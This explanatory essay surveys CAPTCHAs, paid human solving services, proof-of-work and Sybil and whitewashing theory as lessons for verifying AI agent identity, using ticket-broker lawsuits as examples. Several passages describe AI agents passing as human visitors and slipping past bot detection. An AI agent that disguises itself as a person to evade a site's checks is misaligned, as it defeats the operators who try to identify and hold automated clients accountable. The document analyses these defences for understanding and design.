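# Lessons from bot detection and Sybil resistance for AI agent identity

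## What identity checks on the internet try to establish

Websites have tried for about thirty years to find out who or what is making a request before they act on it. Login pages, distorted words to type out, codes sent to a phone and credit-card forms all serve that purpose, though they establish different things. For most of that time, the unwelcome visitor was either a bot (a program that follows a script to make requests) or a person using many accounts to pass for many people.

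AI agents have now joined them. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses its own steps towards a goal. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through the tools its surrounding software provides, observes the result and plans again. A bot written for one order form usually breaks when the form changes, whereas an agent trying to buy two tickets can read the new form and carry on. Each has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and that others can hold accountable for it.

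Several groups want to give AI agents identities that websites could check. Earlier identity checks often failed to stop hired people, bought accounts and software that imitated human visitors. The history of those checks is some of the best evidence on how well the new proposals might work.

A ticket shop that allows four tickets per buyer is a convenient example because the rule is simple and people have worked hard to evade rules like it. The U.S. *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* made it unlawful to circumvent the measures a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits. The lawsuits under that Act describe the evasion in unusual detail.

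### Four claims a check can support

During a big sale, a script can submit orders faster than anyone can type, so an online shop wants evidence that **a human is present**. The best-known way to get it is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

Human presence does much less for the four-ticket rule. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, alleged that the broker Elite Events employed hundreds of buyers, many of them abroad, and used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to one Metallica concert with a limit of six. A CAPTCHA is no obstacle to a hired person. Another broker, Key Investment Group, turned the point into a legal defence: it used no bots, it argued, so the Act did not apply. The judge rejected that reading in April 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026),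 since the statute covers "any person". (The ruling only refused to dismiss the case. It took the FTC's allegations as true for that purpose, and nobody has yet proved them.)

The shop also probably doesn't need a human at the keyboard. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that an agent acting for a person should inherit that person's presumption of access, "no more, no less". A fan who sends an agent to buy two tickets is still within the four-ticket limit. The shop could object that agents are faster than people in the queue. It could use a lottery instead, but then each extra identity would get an extra entry.

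The limit depends on a different claim, that **each party holds only one identity**. In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many identities that others take to be separate parties. Sellers cannot observe directly whether a buyer has only one identity, so they check things that most people have only a few of. The FTC's complaint against Elite Events lists accounts, credit cards, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the network addresses that requests come from). All of these can be bought. Key Investment Group allegedly created, bought or otherwise obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, along with thousands of card numbers and hundreds of SIM cards.

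It allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six. That averages fewer than six per account, so every account could have kept to the limit while the party behind them bought about 45 times as many tickets as it allowed. At a Bruce Springsteen show with a limit of four, the same as the example shop's, the FTC counts 277 accounts and 1,530 tickets. That averages more than five per account, so at least some individual accounts also exceeded the limit.

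A third claim is that **this is the same party as before**. Passwords and cryptographic keys support this claim. The shop needs it to show buyers their own orders, pay refunds to the right account and keep bans in force. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a login verifies only control of an account, and that a program can use valid credentials as well as a person can. Control can also pass to someone else, as when Key Investment Group allegedly bought hundreds of its accounts from people unrelated to the firm.

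Continuity also depends on the customer choosing to log in, and this weakness matters more for what follows. A customer who doesn't want the shop to recognise them can open a new account, and no login system can show that the account belongs to an existing customer. A ban therefore needs the second claim as well as the third.

Finally, the shop may want to know that **someone answerable can be reached**. If a payment turns out to be fraudulent, the shop needs a person or company it can bill, sue or report, whether or not a human clicked the button and however many accounts that human had. The order in the Elite Events settlement, for example, binds the firm's two owners by name, forbids them to use multiple accounts to get around ticket limits and bars them from paying with anyone else's card. But reaching someone doesn't guarantee recovering the money. The order also imposes more than $10.7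 million in penalties, of which the FTC agreed to suspend all but $300,000 because the defendants could not pay.

Writers on AI agents tend to care most about this last claim. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that this human authorized what it is doing. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes unique identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developers and deployer (the company that runs the AI system for its users).

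An identity check can support one of these claims without supporting the others. A proof of personhood, a method for giving each human at most one identity in a system, can support uniqueness while leaving the person anonymous and impossible for the shop to reach. A registered company is reachable but may run a thousand agents. Xu and Li would add another claim, that a language model is taking part in the interaction, so that services built for agents can block simple scripts. Eight models scored 96.5% overall on their test questions, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Their test would be of little use to the ticket shop, since a broker's agent would pass as easily as a fan's.

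### Two attacks, and three ways for an agent to arrive

Two attacks matter most for agent identity. In one, an agent poses as a human, which makes the shop's evidence of human presence worthless. In the other, known in the literature as whitewashing, an operator responds to each ban by taking a new account, key or name with no record. Unlike a Sybil attacker, who holds many identities at once, a whitewasher may need only one at a time, provided that another is always available.

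People already evade purchase limits by hand. The FTC has sued the ticket broker REPS & Company, whose workers, most of them in the Philippines, allegedly ran thousands of purchasing accounts. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits*, when sellers blocked a purchase, the staff allegedly got around the restriction by slightly changing a name or address. Capable agents could plausibly take over that clerical work, but their operators would still have to pay for card numbers and phone numbers.

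How an agent presents itself determines which attack, if any, it is part of. In the Help Net Security interview *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed of the vendor Resemble AI sorts agents into declared, undeclared and disguised. A declared agent identifies itself as automated in the label its browser sends or in a signed header. An undeclared agent does not identify itself as automated but makes no effort to hide it, and leaves the usual traces of browser-automation tools. A disguised agent has its identity or browser characteristics altered so that it looks like a human visitor.

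The last two are harder to tell apart than those definitions suggest. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) note in *FP-Agent* that many browsing agents run in ordinary browsers with generic labels, and that some run on the user's own machine and home connection. They tested seven widely known agents, five commercial and two open-source, on their own site, and Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. So an agent can pass for a person even if nobody set out to disguise it. The ticket shop's logs look the same whether or not the disguise was deliberate, so the shop would need another way to find out what the operator intended.

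### What an agent-identity scheme is for

An agent-identity scheme gives a website something to check about the agent itself. This may be a signature on the agent's requests, as in Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard by which automated clients sign with a cryptographic key. It may also be a registry entry, or a credential that ties the agent to a person or company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early statement of what proponents want. It proposes an ID made up of an identifier for one instance of a system, roughly one user's chat session, and attributes such as safety documentation, past incidents and links to the instances that created it. People would then know whom to contact when an agent malfunctions and whom to investigate when it does harm. For example, a forum can revoke a spamming agent's access, but the agent can move on to another forum.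 If the agent had an ID, several forums could report it to its deployer, who could shut it down. In another scenario, an agent sets up sub-agents to make scam calls, and police follow the links between IDs back to the user who started the first agent. The paper recommends limited experiments in areas such as financial transactions, and would still admit agents without IDs, possibly at a slower rate.

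Such an ID supports continuity and answerability. It does not help enforce the four-ticket limit, because each new chat session gets a new ID even when the user is the same. A deployer could attach a user identifier, but Chan and colleagues suggest that, for privacy reasons, this may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. They also note that a user can break the link to an old session by copying its contents into a new one, that people can lend their IDs, and that those who run a model on their own hardware have no deployer to issue one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could be stolen.

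Operators also need a reason to present an ID. One idea in Chan and colleagues' paper is to demand IDs from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA-like test, and to restrict service for those who have none. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a possible two-tier web that would do something similar on a larger scale, giving access to trusted, identified agents and restricting anonymous ones. Both arrangements depend on detection, because a site won't ask for an ID from an agent that passes as human. Chan and colleagues treat CAPTCHA-like tests as an interim option. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to say whether identity frameworks for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

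### Error rates and the cost of an identity

Evaluations of these defences often use three quantities. The detection rate is the share of automated visits that a defence classifies as automated. The false positive rate is the share of human visits that it wrongly classifies as automated. Identity cost is the cost of obtaining one more identity that the system accepts.

The detection rate and the false positive rate are easy to misread because they are shares of different groups. In an invented example, the ticket shop receives 1,000,000 visits, 50,000 of them from disguised agents, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

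| Illustration | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised agents | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| People | 9,500 | 940,500 | 950,000 |

About one in six of the 54,500 visits that the shop blocks comes from a person, even though the detector misjudges only one person in a hundred. The proportion depends heavily on how common the agents are. If agents made only 5,000 of the same million visits, the same detector would block 4,500 agents and 9,950 people, so most of those blocked would be genuine customers. A shop can therefore learn very little from a detection rate about whom it will block unless it also has the false positive rate and an estimate of how much of its traffic comes from agents.

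How much the 5,000 misses matter depends on what an identity costs. Suppose the operator loses one identity with each detection, and every attempt has the same independent 10% chance of success. The operator then needs ten identities on average to get in once, which costs $10 if each identity costs $1. Real attempts are hardly independent, since the operator and the shop can both learn from earlier ones, but the calculation shows why a good detector may achieve little where identities are cheap.

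In the REPS case, the FTC alleges that the company used about 1,300 accounts for one Beyoncé concert and made about $833,000 in profit. If that profit excludes what the accounts cost, and the company used each account only for that concert, the break-even price was about $640 per account. If the company had lost nine accounts for every one that worked, the break-even price would have been about $64. The actual break-even price was probably higher, because the company could use surviving accounts again for later concerts.

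## Text CAPTCHAs and the paid solvers who beat them, 1997 to 2014

In the 1990s an extra account or submission on a free website cost a bot's operator almost nothing. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista began asking anyone who submitted a web address for indexing to type the distorted characters shown on the page. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the patent that Mark Lillibridge and three co-inventors filed for this test in 1998. In the patented method, a server turns random characters into a riddle and drops the connection if it doesn't receive a correct answer in time.

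AltaVista meant only to defeat off-the-shelf software for reading printed text, but a group at Carnegie Mellon University wanted a more general test. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) gives examples of why websites needed one. In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. It recorded IP addresses to prevent repeat votes, but students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT replied with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Bots were also signing up for thousands of free Yahoo email accounts a minute.

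Both were Sybil attacks, but the group proposed checking only whether a user was human, not whether the same person had already taken part. A student could still vote a hundred times by hand, though only as fast as a person can type.

### The argument of 2003

Von Ahn and colleagues introduced the name CAPTCHA in 2000 and published the formal theory in 2003. They point out that nobody can prove that every program will fail a test that people pass, because the human brain is itself a program that passes. Cryptographers face a similar difficulty, so they assume that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly and then show that breaking a code would require doing so. The CAPTCHA theory uses the same kind of argument, with an unsolved AI problem in place of factoring.

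Their definition has three numbers in it. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a share α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
- Anyone who has a program that passes it with probability greater than η can use that program to solve a hard AI problem.

For instance, with α = 0.9, β = 0.95 and η = 0.01, nine people in ten would pass more than 95% of the time, and a program that passed more than 1% of the time would be a research result. An "AI problem" is a set of questions, a probability distribution over them and a function that gives the right answers. It is hard if no current program can answer a stated share of the questions correctly within a stated time, and if AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to write. The security of the test therefore depends on agreement among researchers, which can change.

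The definition also assumes that the attacker knows how the test works, except for the random choices made for each visitor. This rules out a test that draws its questions from a secret book, because an attacker who got the book could pass without any advance in AI.

The paper proves that two families of tests fit the definition. In one, the site distorts a picture and asks for its label, so passing the test is almost the same as solving the labelling problem. In the other, the site shows a picture beside a distorted picture and asks whether they match. For this second family, the paper proves that a program that passes with probability η on a collection of n pictures can be used to recover the original of a distorted picture at least η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)) of the time. For 1,000 pictures and a program that passes 99% of the time, that guarantees only about 4.7%. Guessing would succeed 0.1%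 of the time if all the pictures were equally common, so the program must do better than guessing, but the proof doesn't show that it comes close to solving the problem.

The paper calls the result a win-win situation. Either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. Few codes have that property, since a fast way to factor numbers, for example, would be useful mainly for breaking more codes.

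A site could also respond to a moderately good program by repeating the test. Suppose a person passes 90% of the time and the best program 10%, and each attempt is independent. If the site sets five puzzles and requires three correct answers, the person gets through about 99% of the time and the program less than 1%. But the person must then solve at least three puzzles instead of one.

### Better programs and harder puzzles

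Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), attacked two CAPTCHAs designed at Carnegie Mellon. EZ-Gimpy, which Yahoo used, showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. Gimpy showed several overlapping words and asked for three of them. Their program recorded the relative positions of points along the edges of each shape, then looked for the closest match among the words in the test's dictionary. It identified the word in 176 of 191 EZ-Gimpy images (92%) and passed Gimpy on 33% of 24 images. Moy and colleagues, in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs* (2004), reached 99% on EZ-Gimpy.

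The news article *Up to the Challenge* reports two reactions to the attack. Manuel Blum, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, was "impressed . . . and grateful", particularly because the attackers had used a general technique. Udi Manber of Yahoo thought the result was nice from an academic point of view, but from Yahoo's he saw "more work to be done".

The gain for AI was smaller than the theory implied. EZ-Gimpy used only 561 words, so the program could choose from a short list. Von Ahn and colleagues had also conceded that there was no proof that a program that passed Yahoo's test could read text distorted in other ways.

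Yahoo introduced a second version of its CAPTCHA in August 2004, and Ticketmaster and Google used strings of letters that were not always dictionary words. Attackers could not match those strings against a short list of words, but people probably found them harder to read too, since a familiar word helps a reader make out an unclear letter.

By 2005 software could recognise single distorted letters better than people could, as Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues recount in *The End is Nigh* (2014). Software was still bad at finding where one letter ended and the next began, so designers squeezed letters together and drew lines through them.

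Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, tried a single tool, Decaptcha, on 15 tests from popular websites. They counted a test as broken if the tool solved at least 1% of its puzzles. This threshold was lenient to designers, whose commonly accepted goal was a success rate of at most 0.01% for machines and at least 90% for people, according to Yan and El Ahmad (2011) in *Captcha Robustness*. Decaptcha still broke 13 of the 15, solving five of them at least half the time. Some of these successes owed little to better reading. For example, eBay and Baidu always used the same number of characters, so an attacker could make a good guess at where to cut the image. Breaking tests in this way contributed very little to AI research.

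Only Google's test and reCAPTCHA, which Google had bought in 2009, resisted. Bursztein and colleagues advised designers to vary the number and size of the characters, which hardly bothers people, and to avoid complicated character sets, which confuse people without doing much to stop software. The security site Darknet reported that two of the affected sites, Digg and the payment service Authorize.net, switched to reCAPTCHA instead.

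That switch probably caused more customers to fail the puzzle. In the human trials that Bursztein and colleagues cite, people solved 95–98% of Authorize.net's puzzles but only 72–75% of reCAPTCHA's. If those figures carried over to paying customers, failures would have risen from at most one in twenty to about one in four. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) reports that reCAPTCHA checked only one of the two words it displayed and allowed a small error, so the true rise was probably smaller.

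Earlier programs cut a CAPTCHA image into letters before recognising them, so each new design needed a new way of cutting. Designers relied on that separate step, and the 2014 attack by Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues removed it. Their program considered a great many possible cuts, scored how much each resulting piece looked like a letter, and chose the answer with the most support across all of them. Wrong cuts mostly produced pieces that didn't look like letters, so the program could use recognition to find the right cuts. Early versions could take nine hours to solve a 12-letter puzzle, but the team later made the program much faster with a small loss of accuracy.

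| Test | People | Decaptcha, 2011 | Combined method, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize.net | 95–98% | 66% | Not tested |
| eBay | 93% | 43% | 51% |
| Baidu (2011 version) | 90–93% | 1–10% | 39% |
| reCAPTCHA (2011 version) | 72–75% | No success | 23% |

(The researchers had no certain answers for the puzzles they gave to people, so the first column is an estimate. The abstract of the 2014 paper also gives a higher figure for reCAPTCHA, 33%, than its detailed list of results.)

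By 2013, Baidu had switched to hollow letters, and the program's success rate rose from 39% to 55%. reCAPTCHA had distorted its text more aggressively, which reduced the program's success rate by only a third of a percentage point. In 2013, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google took a neural network built to read house numbers in street photographs, applied it to reCAPTCHA's text, and reported very high accuracy. These later attacks fit the win-win argument much better than Decaptcha's shortcuts because they came from general progress in reading images. Because of that progress, Bursztein and colleagues now mark the attacks and design advice in their 2011 paper as obsolete.

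In December 2014 Google replaced reCAPTCHA's default puzzle with a tickbox backed by risk analysis. The success rates above are out of date, and text tests no longer stop frontier models. By 2023, according to Rijo, a study with 1,400 participants had found that automated solvers were nearly 100% accurate on distorted text, compared with 50–84% for people.

### Hiring people to pass

Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues thought it safe to publish their method partly because it was cheaper for criminals to pay people to solve the puzzles. A hired worker passes like anyone else, so the site loses its protection and no AI problem gets solved, an outcome the win-win argument leaves out.

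Motoyama and colleagues traced paid CAPTCHA solving back to a 2006 advertisement for a full-time solver, which drew bids of about $10 per thousand puzzles. By 2010 it had become a routine service. When a customer's sign-up program reached Gmail's CAPTCHA, it sent the image to DeCaptcher, a service that charged $2 per thousand. DeCaptcher passed the image to a worker on an affiliated site, who earned $1 per thousand for typing answers. The program then entered the answer on Gmail's form.

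The researchers studied this market as customers and as workers. As customers, they bought from eight services over about five months, sending a puzzle to all of them every five minutes. The puzzles came from 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA. They treated the most common answer as correct, but when they checked about a thousand images by hand, this method had failed on roughly 8%, so the workers were probably somewhat more accurate than the results suggest. As workers, they joined two job sites. To avoid helping anyone break into a website, they sent each puzzle they received back through the same service for someone else to solve. They also interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr. E.

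The eight services charged $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. At seven of them, 86–89% of answers were correct. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three-quarters arrived within 20 seconds, well inside the time limits of most websites. Antigate, one of the two cheapest services, solved between 27 and 41 CAPTCHAs a second without reaching its limit, which implies that at least 400 to 500 people were working for it at once.

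Paid solvers earned very little. Wages had been as high as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007, but by 2010 the usual rate was $0.75, and some workers got $0.50. On the site that supplied Antigate, the hundred best-paid workers averaged $106 in December 2009 and $47 the following month, after the site cut its bonuses. The researchers also sent out images containing a question, in 14 languages, about the current time. Workers most often retyped the question, but 78% of the recognisable times they gave matched the time zone that covers China.

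Software could not compete with those wages in 2010. Mr. E had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time". Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a solver that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time would have to be used more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than paying people $0.50 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Websites changed their tests long before a solver could reach that many uses. After a blog reported a working reCAPTCHA solver in December 2009, reCAPTCHA had a new design within six weeks.

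The researchers concluded that a careful website could largely stop software from solving its CAPTCHAs. That was reasonable in 2010, but it depended on each new design requiring a new program. The 2014 method handled eight designs without adjustment. The later *A simple generic attack on text captchas* reports success rates of 5–77% on CAPTCHAs that included those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, taking under 15 seconds each on an ordinary desktop computer.

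New CAPTCHA designs had never troubled the paid solvers much. In December 2009, Microsoft put a test on one of its sites that asked visitors to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Within about six weeks, DeCaptcher was selling solutions at twice its usual price, and 46.5% of them were correct.

### What a thousand accounts were worth

Whether any of this made a CAPTCHA useless depended on what it protected. In 2010 the cheaper services charged $1 to $2 per thousand solved puzzles. If about one answer in seven was wrong and the buyer paid for those too, a thousand correct answers cost roughly $1.16 to $2.33. Motoyama and colleagues give $8 as a typical asking price for a thousand Gmail accounts on the underground market, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

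| For 1,000 Gmail accounts | Cheapest solving | Dearer solving |
|---|---|---|
| Asking price | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Cost of correct answers | $1.16 | $2.33 |
| Left for other costs and profit | $6.84 | $5.67 |

The CAPTCHA therefore took between 15% and 29% of the seller's revenue. A spammer who kept the accounts would do a different sum. The paper uses an estimate that one spam message for pharmaceuticals earned about $0.00001, so an account that cost $0.001 to open would pay for itself after 100 messages. If Google closed each account after 50 messages, a thousand accounts would bring in $0.50 and lose money. If it closed them after 1,000, they would bring in $10. (The researchers themselves would take these numbers "with a grain of salt", since the estimate came from one study of a different kind of spam.)

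Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs should be viewed in economic terms. A CAPTCHA didn't prevent automated access, since $1,000 would buy a million solved tests, but it slightly reduced every attacker's profit and stopped anyone who earned less per account than a solved test cost. On this view, a CAPTCHA worked on an obscure blog, where a spam comment was worth almost nothing, and failed wherever an account was valuable. The price was negligible for the ticket brokers in the previous section, who could afford hundreds of dollars per account.

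Krebs on Security (2012) was harsher, arguing that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective against automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. This conflicts less than it seems to with the view of Motoyama and colleagues, who were asking how many attackers the test made unprofitable, whereas Krebs was asking whether it kept attackers out. Mr. E had thousands of customers, but 5 to 10 of them generated 75% of the traffic, which suggests that a few efficient businesses could pay for solving at a scale that most could not.

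The price of solving CAPTCHAs kept falling after 2010, though slowly. Antigate's customers paid 70 cents to $1 per thousand in January 2012, according to Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012). Rijo writes that in 2026 the service 2Captcha advertised solving ordinary image puzzles for $0.50 to $1 per thousand, using software first and people as a fallback. To raise attackers' costs, a website had to require something scarcer than a few seconds of a person's attention.

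By 2010, Google had already begun asking for a code sent to a phone when a visitor passed the CAPTCHA but looked suspicious, for instance because several sign-ups had come from the same IP address. Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per thousand, became hard to find at any price. Such checks cost more to run and annoy more customers, so Motoyama and colleagues suggested holding them back until the point where an attacker would start to make a profit. They expected attackers to respond by making money from hijacked smartphones.

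## What theory found about identities that cost nothing, 2001 to 2005

A CAPTCHA requires human attention for each account, and by 2010 a spammer could buy that attention for a fraction of a cent. An older proposal, *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992), required computer time for each message instead. Mail programs would deliver a message only if the sender's computer had first done a moderately long calculation. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice a ten-second calculation, but a spammer sending a million messages would need almost four months on one computer.

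Between 2001 and 2005, a few researchers asked more generally what a system can do when identities are free. Several of their answers are mathematical proofs. Unlike the success rates of CAPTCHA solvers, these proofs don't go out of date, but they apply only where their assumptions hold.

### A price in computation

Dwork and Naor's calculation must take moderate work, get no easier per answer when someone does it many times, and produce an answer that anyone can check almost instantly. In their example, finding the answer takes ten seconds and checking it takes a hundredth of a second. The sender computes the answer from the message, the time and the recipient's address, so nobody can reuse it for another recipient.

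Requiring this calculation for every message would also stop bulk mail that people want, such as conference announcements. Some of the proposed functions therefore have a shortcut, a secret that makes the calculation easy. A central authority would control the secret, and its agents would use it to process bulk mailings for a fee. Recipients could also exempt friends and mailing lists.

Adam Back later independently invented a similar scheme called hashcash. The sender has to find a string whose hash (a short, random-looking value computed from the string) begins with a certain number of zeros. The only known method is to try strings until one works, and each extra zero doubles the expected work.

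Neither proposal settled how much work to demand. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated the amount in two ways, first for a spammer who bought computers. A $500 machine lasted about a thousand days, so with electricity and a network connection it cost at most $1 a day. To make $1 a day in profit, the spammer had to bring in $2 from each machine. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, that meant sending 40,000 messages a day, which a puzzle taking 2.2 seconds per message would have prevented.

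But spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents a message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. About three messages in 100,000 led to a sale, so an advertiser would pay $33.33 per sale at that price, which was still worthwhile for someone selling mortgage leads at $50. At the higher price a machine needs to send only 2,000 messages a day, so the puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds.

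The second calculation assumed that spammers steal computer time. In January 2004, a single virus had infected between half a million and a million machines. Suppose spammers control a million machines. To reduce spam to one message for every hundred genuine ones, the puzzle for each message must take 346 seconds, which limits a machine to 250 messages a day. An average computer sent about 60 ordinary messages a day, so it would have to work on puzzles for nearly six hours a day.

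Laurie and Clayton then looked at one day's outgoing mail from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider to see which of them these proof-of-work requirements would hurt.

| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Customers over the limit for a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
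| Customers over the limit for an hour | 5% | 13% |

The 0.62% allows for spammers whose machines are four times as fast as those of ordinary customers. The hourly figures are worse because many people switch on a computer shortly before they send their mail, while a spammer's machine can work on puzzles all night.

Back objected that a scheme could require proof of work only for introductions. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), a message to a cryptography mailing list, that such variants might well change the calculations but would add many complications. According to a CircleID writer who had spoken to Dwork, she came to agree that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable. The same article describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to combine puzzles with reputation. They had noticed that a computer with no history that starts sending mail has a more than 95% chance of sending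 spam.

In 2025 the idea came back as a defence against scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Anubis, an open-source program that runs in front of a website, makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before it shows the page. Laurie and Clayton's figures give a rough idea of the cost. If a machine costs $1 a day and solves a one-second puzzle for every page, a million pages cost about $12. To charge even one cent per page, a site would need a puzzle that ran for more than 14 minutes, and few readers would wait that long. A one-second puzzle could therefore deter only scrapers that gain almost nothing from each page.

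### What a system can learn by testing strangers

Requiring each identity to do some computation might still help a system at least tell how many separate parties it is dealing with. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined this possibility for peer-to-peer networks, in which members' computers share work without a central server. Such a network might store a copy of a file with each of three members in case one fails. If all three members are really the same computer, one failure destroys every copy.

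Douceur's model favors the defender. Every message arrives, nobody can forge a signature, and every honest party presents only one identity. Even so, a member can learn about strangers only from a trusted authority, by testing them directly, or from other members' reports. Douceur proves four results about the last two methods. The ticket shop illustrates these results if we suppose that it knows only what its customers' computers can do.

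**A party with more resources can pass as more parties.** The shop has to set a puzzle that its weakest customer can solve. Suppose that customer has an old phone that takes a minute to solve it. A broker whose computer is 40 times as fast can solve 40 puzzles in that minute and open 40 accounts. A harder puzzle would exclude the phone before it stopped the broker. The shop could test storage or communication instead of computation, but the number of accounts the broker can open would still depend only on how unequal the customers' resources are. The broker can also increase that inequality by buying more machines.

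**The tests have to take place at the same time.** Suppose another broker has only the old phone. If the shop tests each account when it signs up, the phone can solve one puzzle a minute and open 1,440 accounts in a day. If the shop tested all those accounts in the same minute, only one would pass. CAPTCHAs have the same weakness when a site shows them only at sign-up.

Storage is a partial exception. The shop could give each account 100 gigabytes of random data to keep and ask for a few pieces of it at unpredictable times. Fifty accounts would then need five terabytes for as long as they existed. But each honest customer would also lose 100 gigabytes permanently, and the test works only if the data fills most of a customer's storage.

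**Vouching can make the problem worse.** Suppose the shop admits any account for which three existing accounts vouch. A broker with three times the weakest customer's resources can pass the direct test three times. Those three accounts can vouch for a fourth, and then for ten thousand more, without solving another puzzle. Three accomplices with one account each could do the same. Requiring a hundred vouchers would raise the cost of starting, but the attacker would have to pay it only once. (Later defences built on friendship links tried to limit the damage by using the fact that fake accounts have few real friends.)

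**Members who vouch for newcomers must also all test them at the same time.** Suppose there are 1,000 honest members, and a newcomer needs 100 of them to vouch for it. If they test at different times, an attacker with even the weakest machine can show one identity to the first hundred members, another to the next hundred, and so on, until it has ten accepted identities. A network that can tolerate a third of its identities being hostile could then tolerate only about 3% of its actual members being hostile.

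To prevent Sybil attacks without an authority, a system would need its members to have nearly equal resources and every member to test all identities at the same time. It would also need more members to vouch for each newcomer than there are hostile or faulty members in the whole system. Douceur argued that no large system could meet these conditions. The alternative was an authority that gives each party one identity.

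The authority can be implicit. One storage network that Douceur discusses derived its members' identities partly from their IP addresses, so it relied on the organisations that hand out addresses. He warned that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would remove much of the protection this gave, although the proposal was unrelated to the network. Google's phone codes depend on telephone companies in much the same way, so getting another account is only as hard as getting another phone number.

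A Sybil attack may still not be worth mounting. The broker with 40 accounts had to pay for a faster computer, and a system that can tolerate some duplicates may only need to keep them expensive. An authority helps little if it issues identities to anyone who pays. But the results show that strangers on an open network cannot work out among themselves, both reliably and with few resources, how many of them there are. AI agents may soon face that situation often. Reid and colleagues use the term "open environments" for settings in which agents meet on public infrastructure with no central governing authority.

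### When cheating and starting again pays

A party that wants only one identity at a time can still escape its record by replacing that identity. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who told an online group for people with eating disorders that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. After the group discovered she was lying, she took her stories to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last heard claiming to be dying of AIDS.

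The condition under which this kind of restart pays is short enough to derive in full. Four quantities matter:

- G is what a party gains by cheating once instead of dealing honestly.
- C is the identity cost.
- D is what a distrusted newcomer forgoes, compared with an established member, until others trust it.
- s is the probability that the party will still want to take part after this deal.

Suppose that an established member who stays can expect future dealings worth W. If it deals honestly now, its expected future is sW. If it cheats and returns under a fresh identity, it gains G immediately, but its expected future falls to s(W − C − D). The difference between the two plans is G − s(C + D), so cheating and restarting pays when

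G > s(C + D).

For a party that is certain to stay, this means the one-off gain exceeds the identity cost plus what a distrusted newcomer forgoes. If identities are free and everyone trusts newcomers, that sum is zero and any gain is enough. Harsher punishment doesn't help. Even if a marketplace bans an account forever, the owner loses at most C + D, because they can always accept that loss and start again.

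Suppose a seller can take $200 by never sending the goods. A new account costs $5, and buyers pay new sellers $10 less on each of their first 12 sales. Cheating and then opening a new account to keep selling would cost the seller $125, so cheating is profitable. If the discount lasted for 20 sales, restarting would cost $205, and the seller would do better to send the goods. But every honest new seller would also lose $200 in discounts.

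Friedman and Resnick study this problem in a repeated game. In each round, the members of a large group play in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the members. Everyone can see what each identity has done before, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old member with a new identity.

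If members cannot change identities, they can easily sustain cooperation by cheating against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else. A member who cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, so they lose more than they gain unless they are likely to leave first. If members can freely take new identities, a cheater can return as a newcomer and avoid the loss.

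A rule that everyone stops cooperating as soon as anyone cheats can, in theory, fully restore cooperation, since no one wants to cause the collapse. But a single malicious member, or a backgammon player whose connection drops at the wrong moment, would end cooperation for the whole group.

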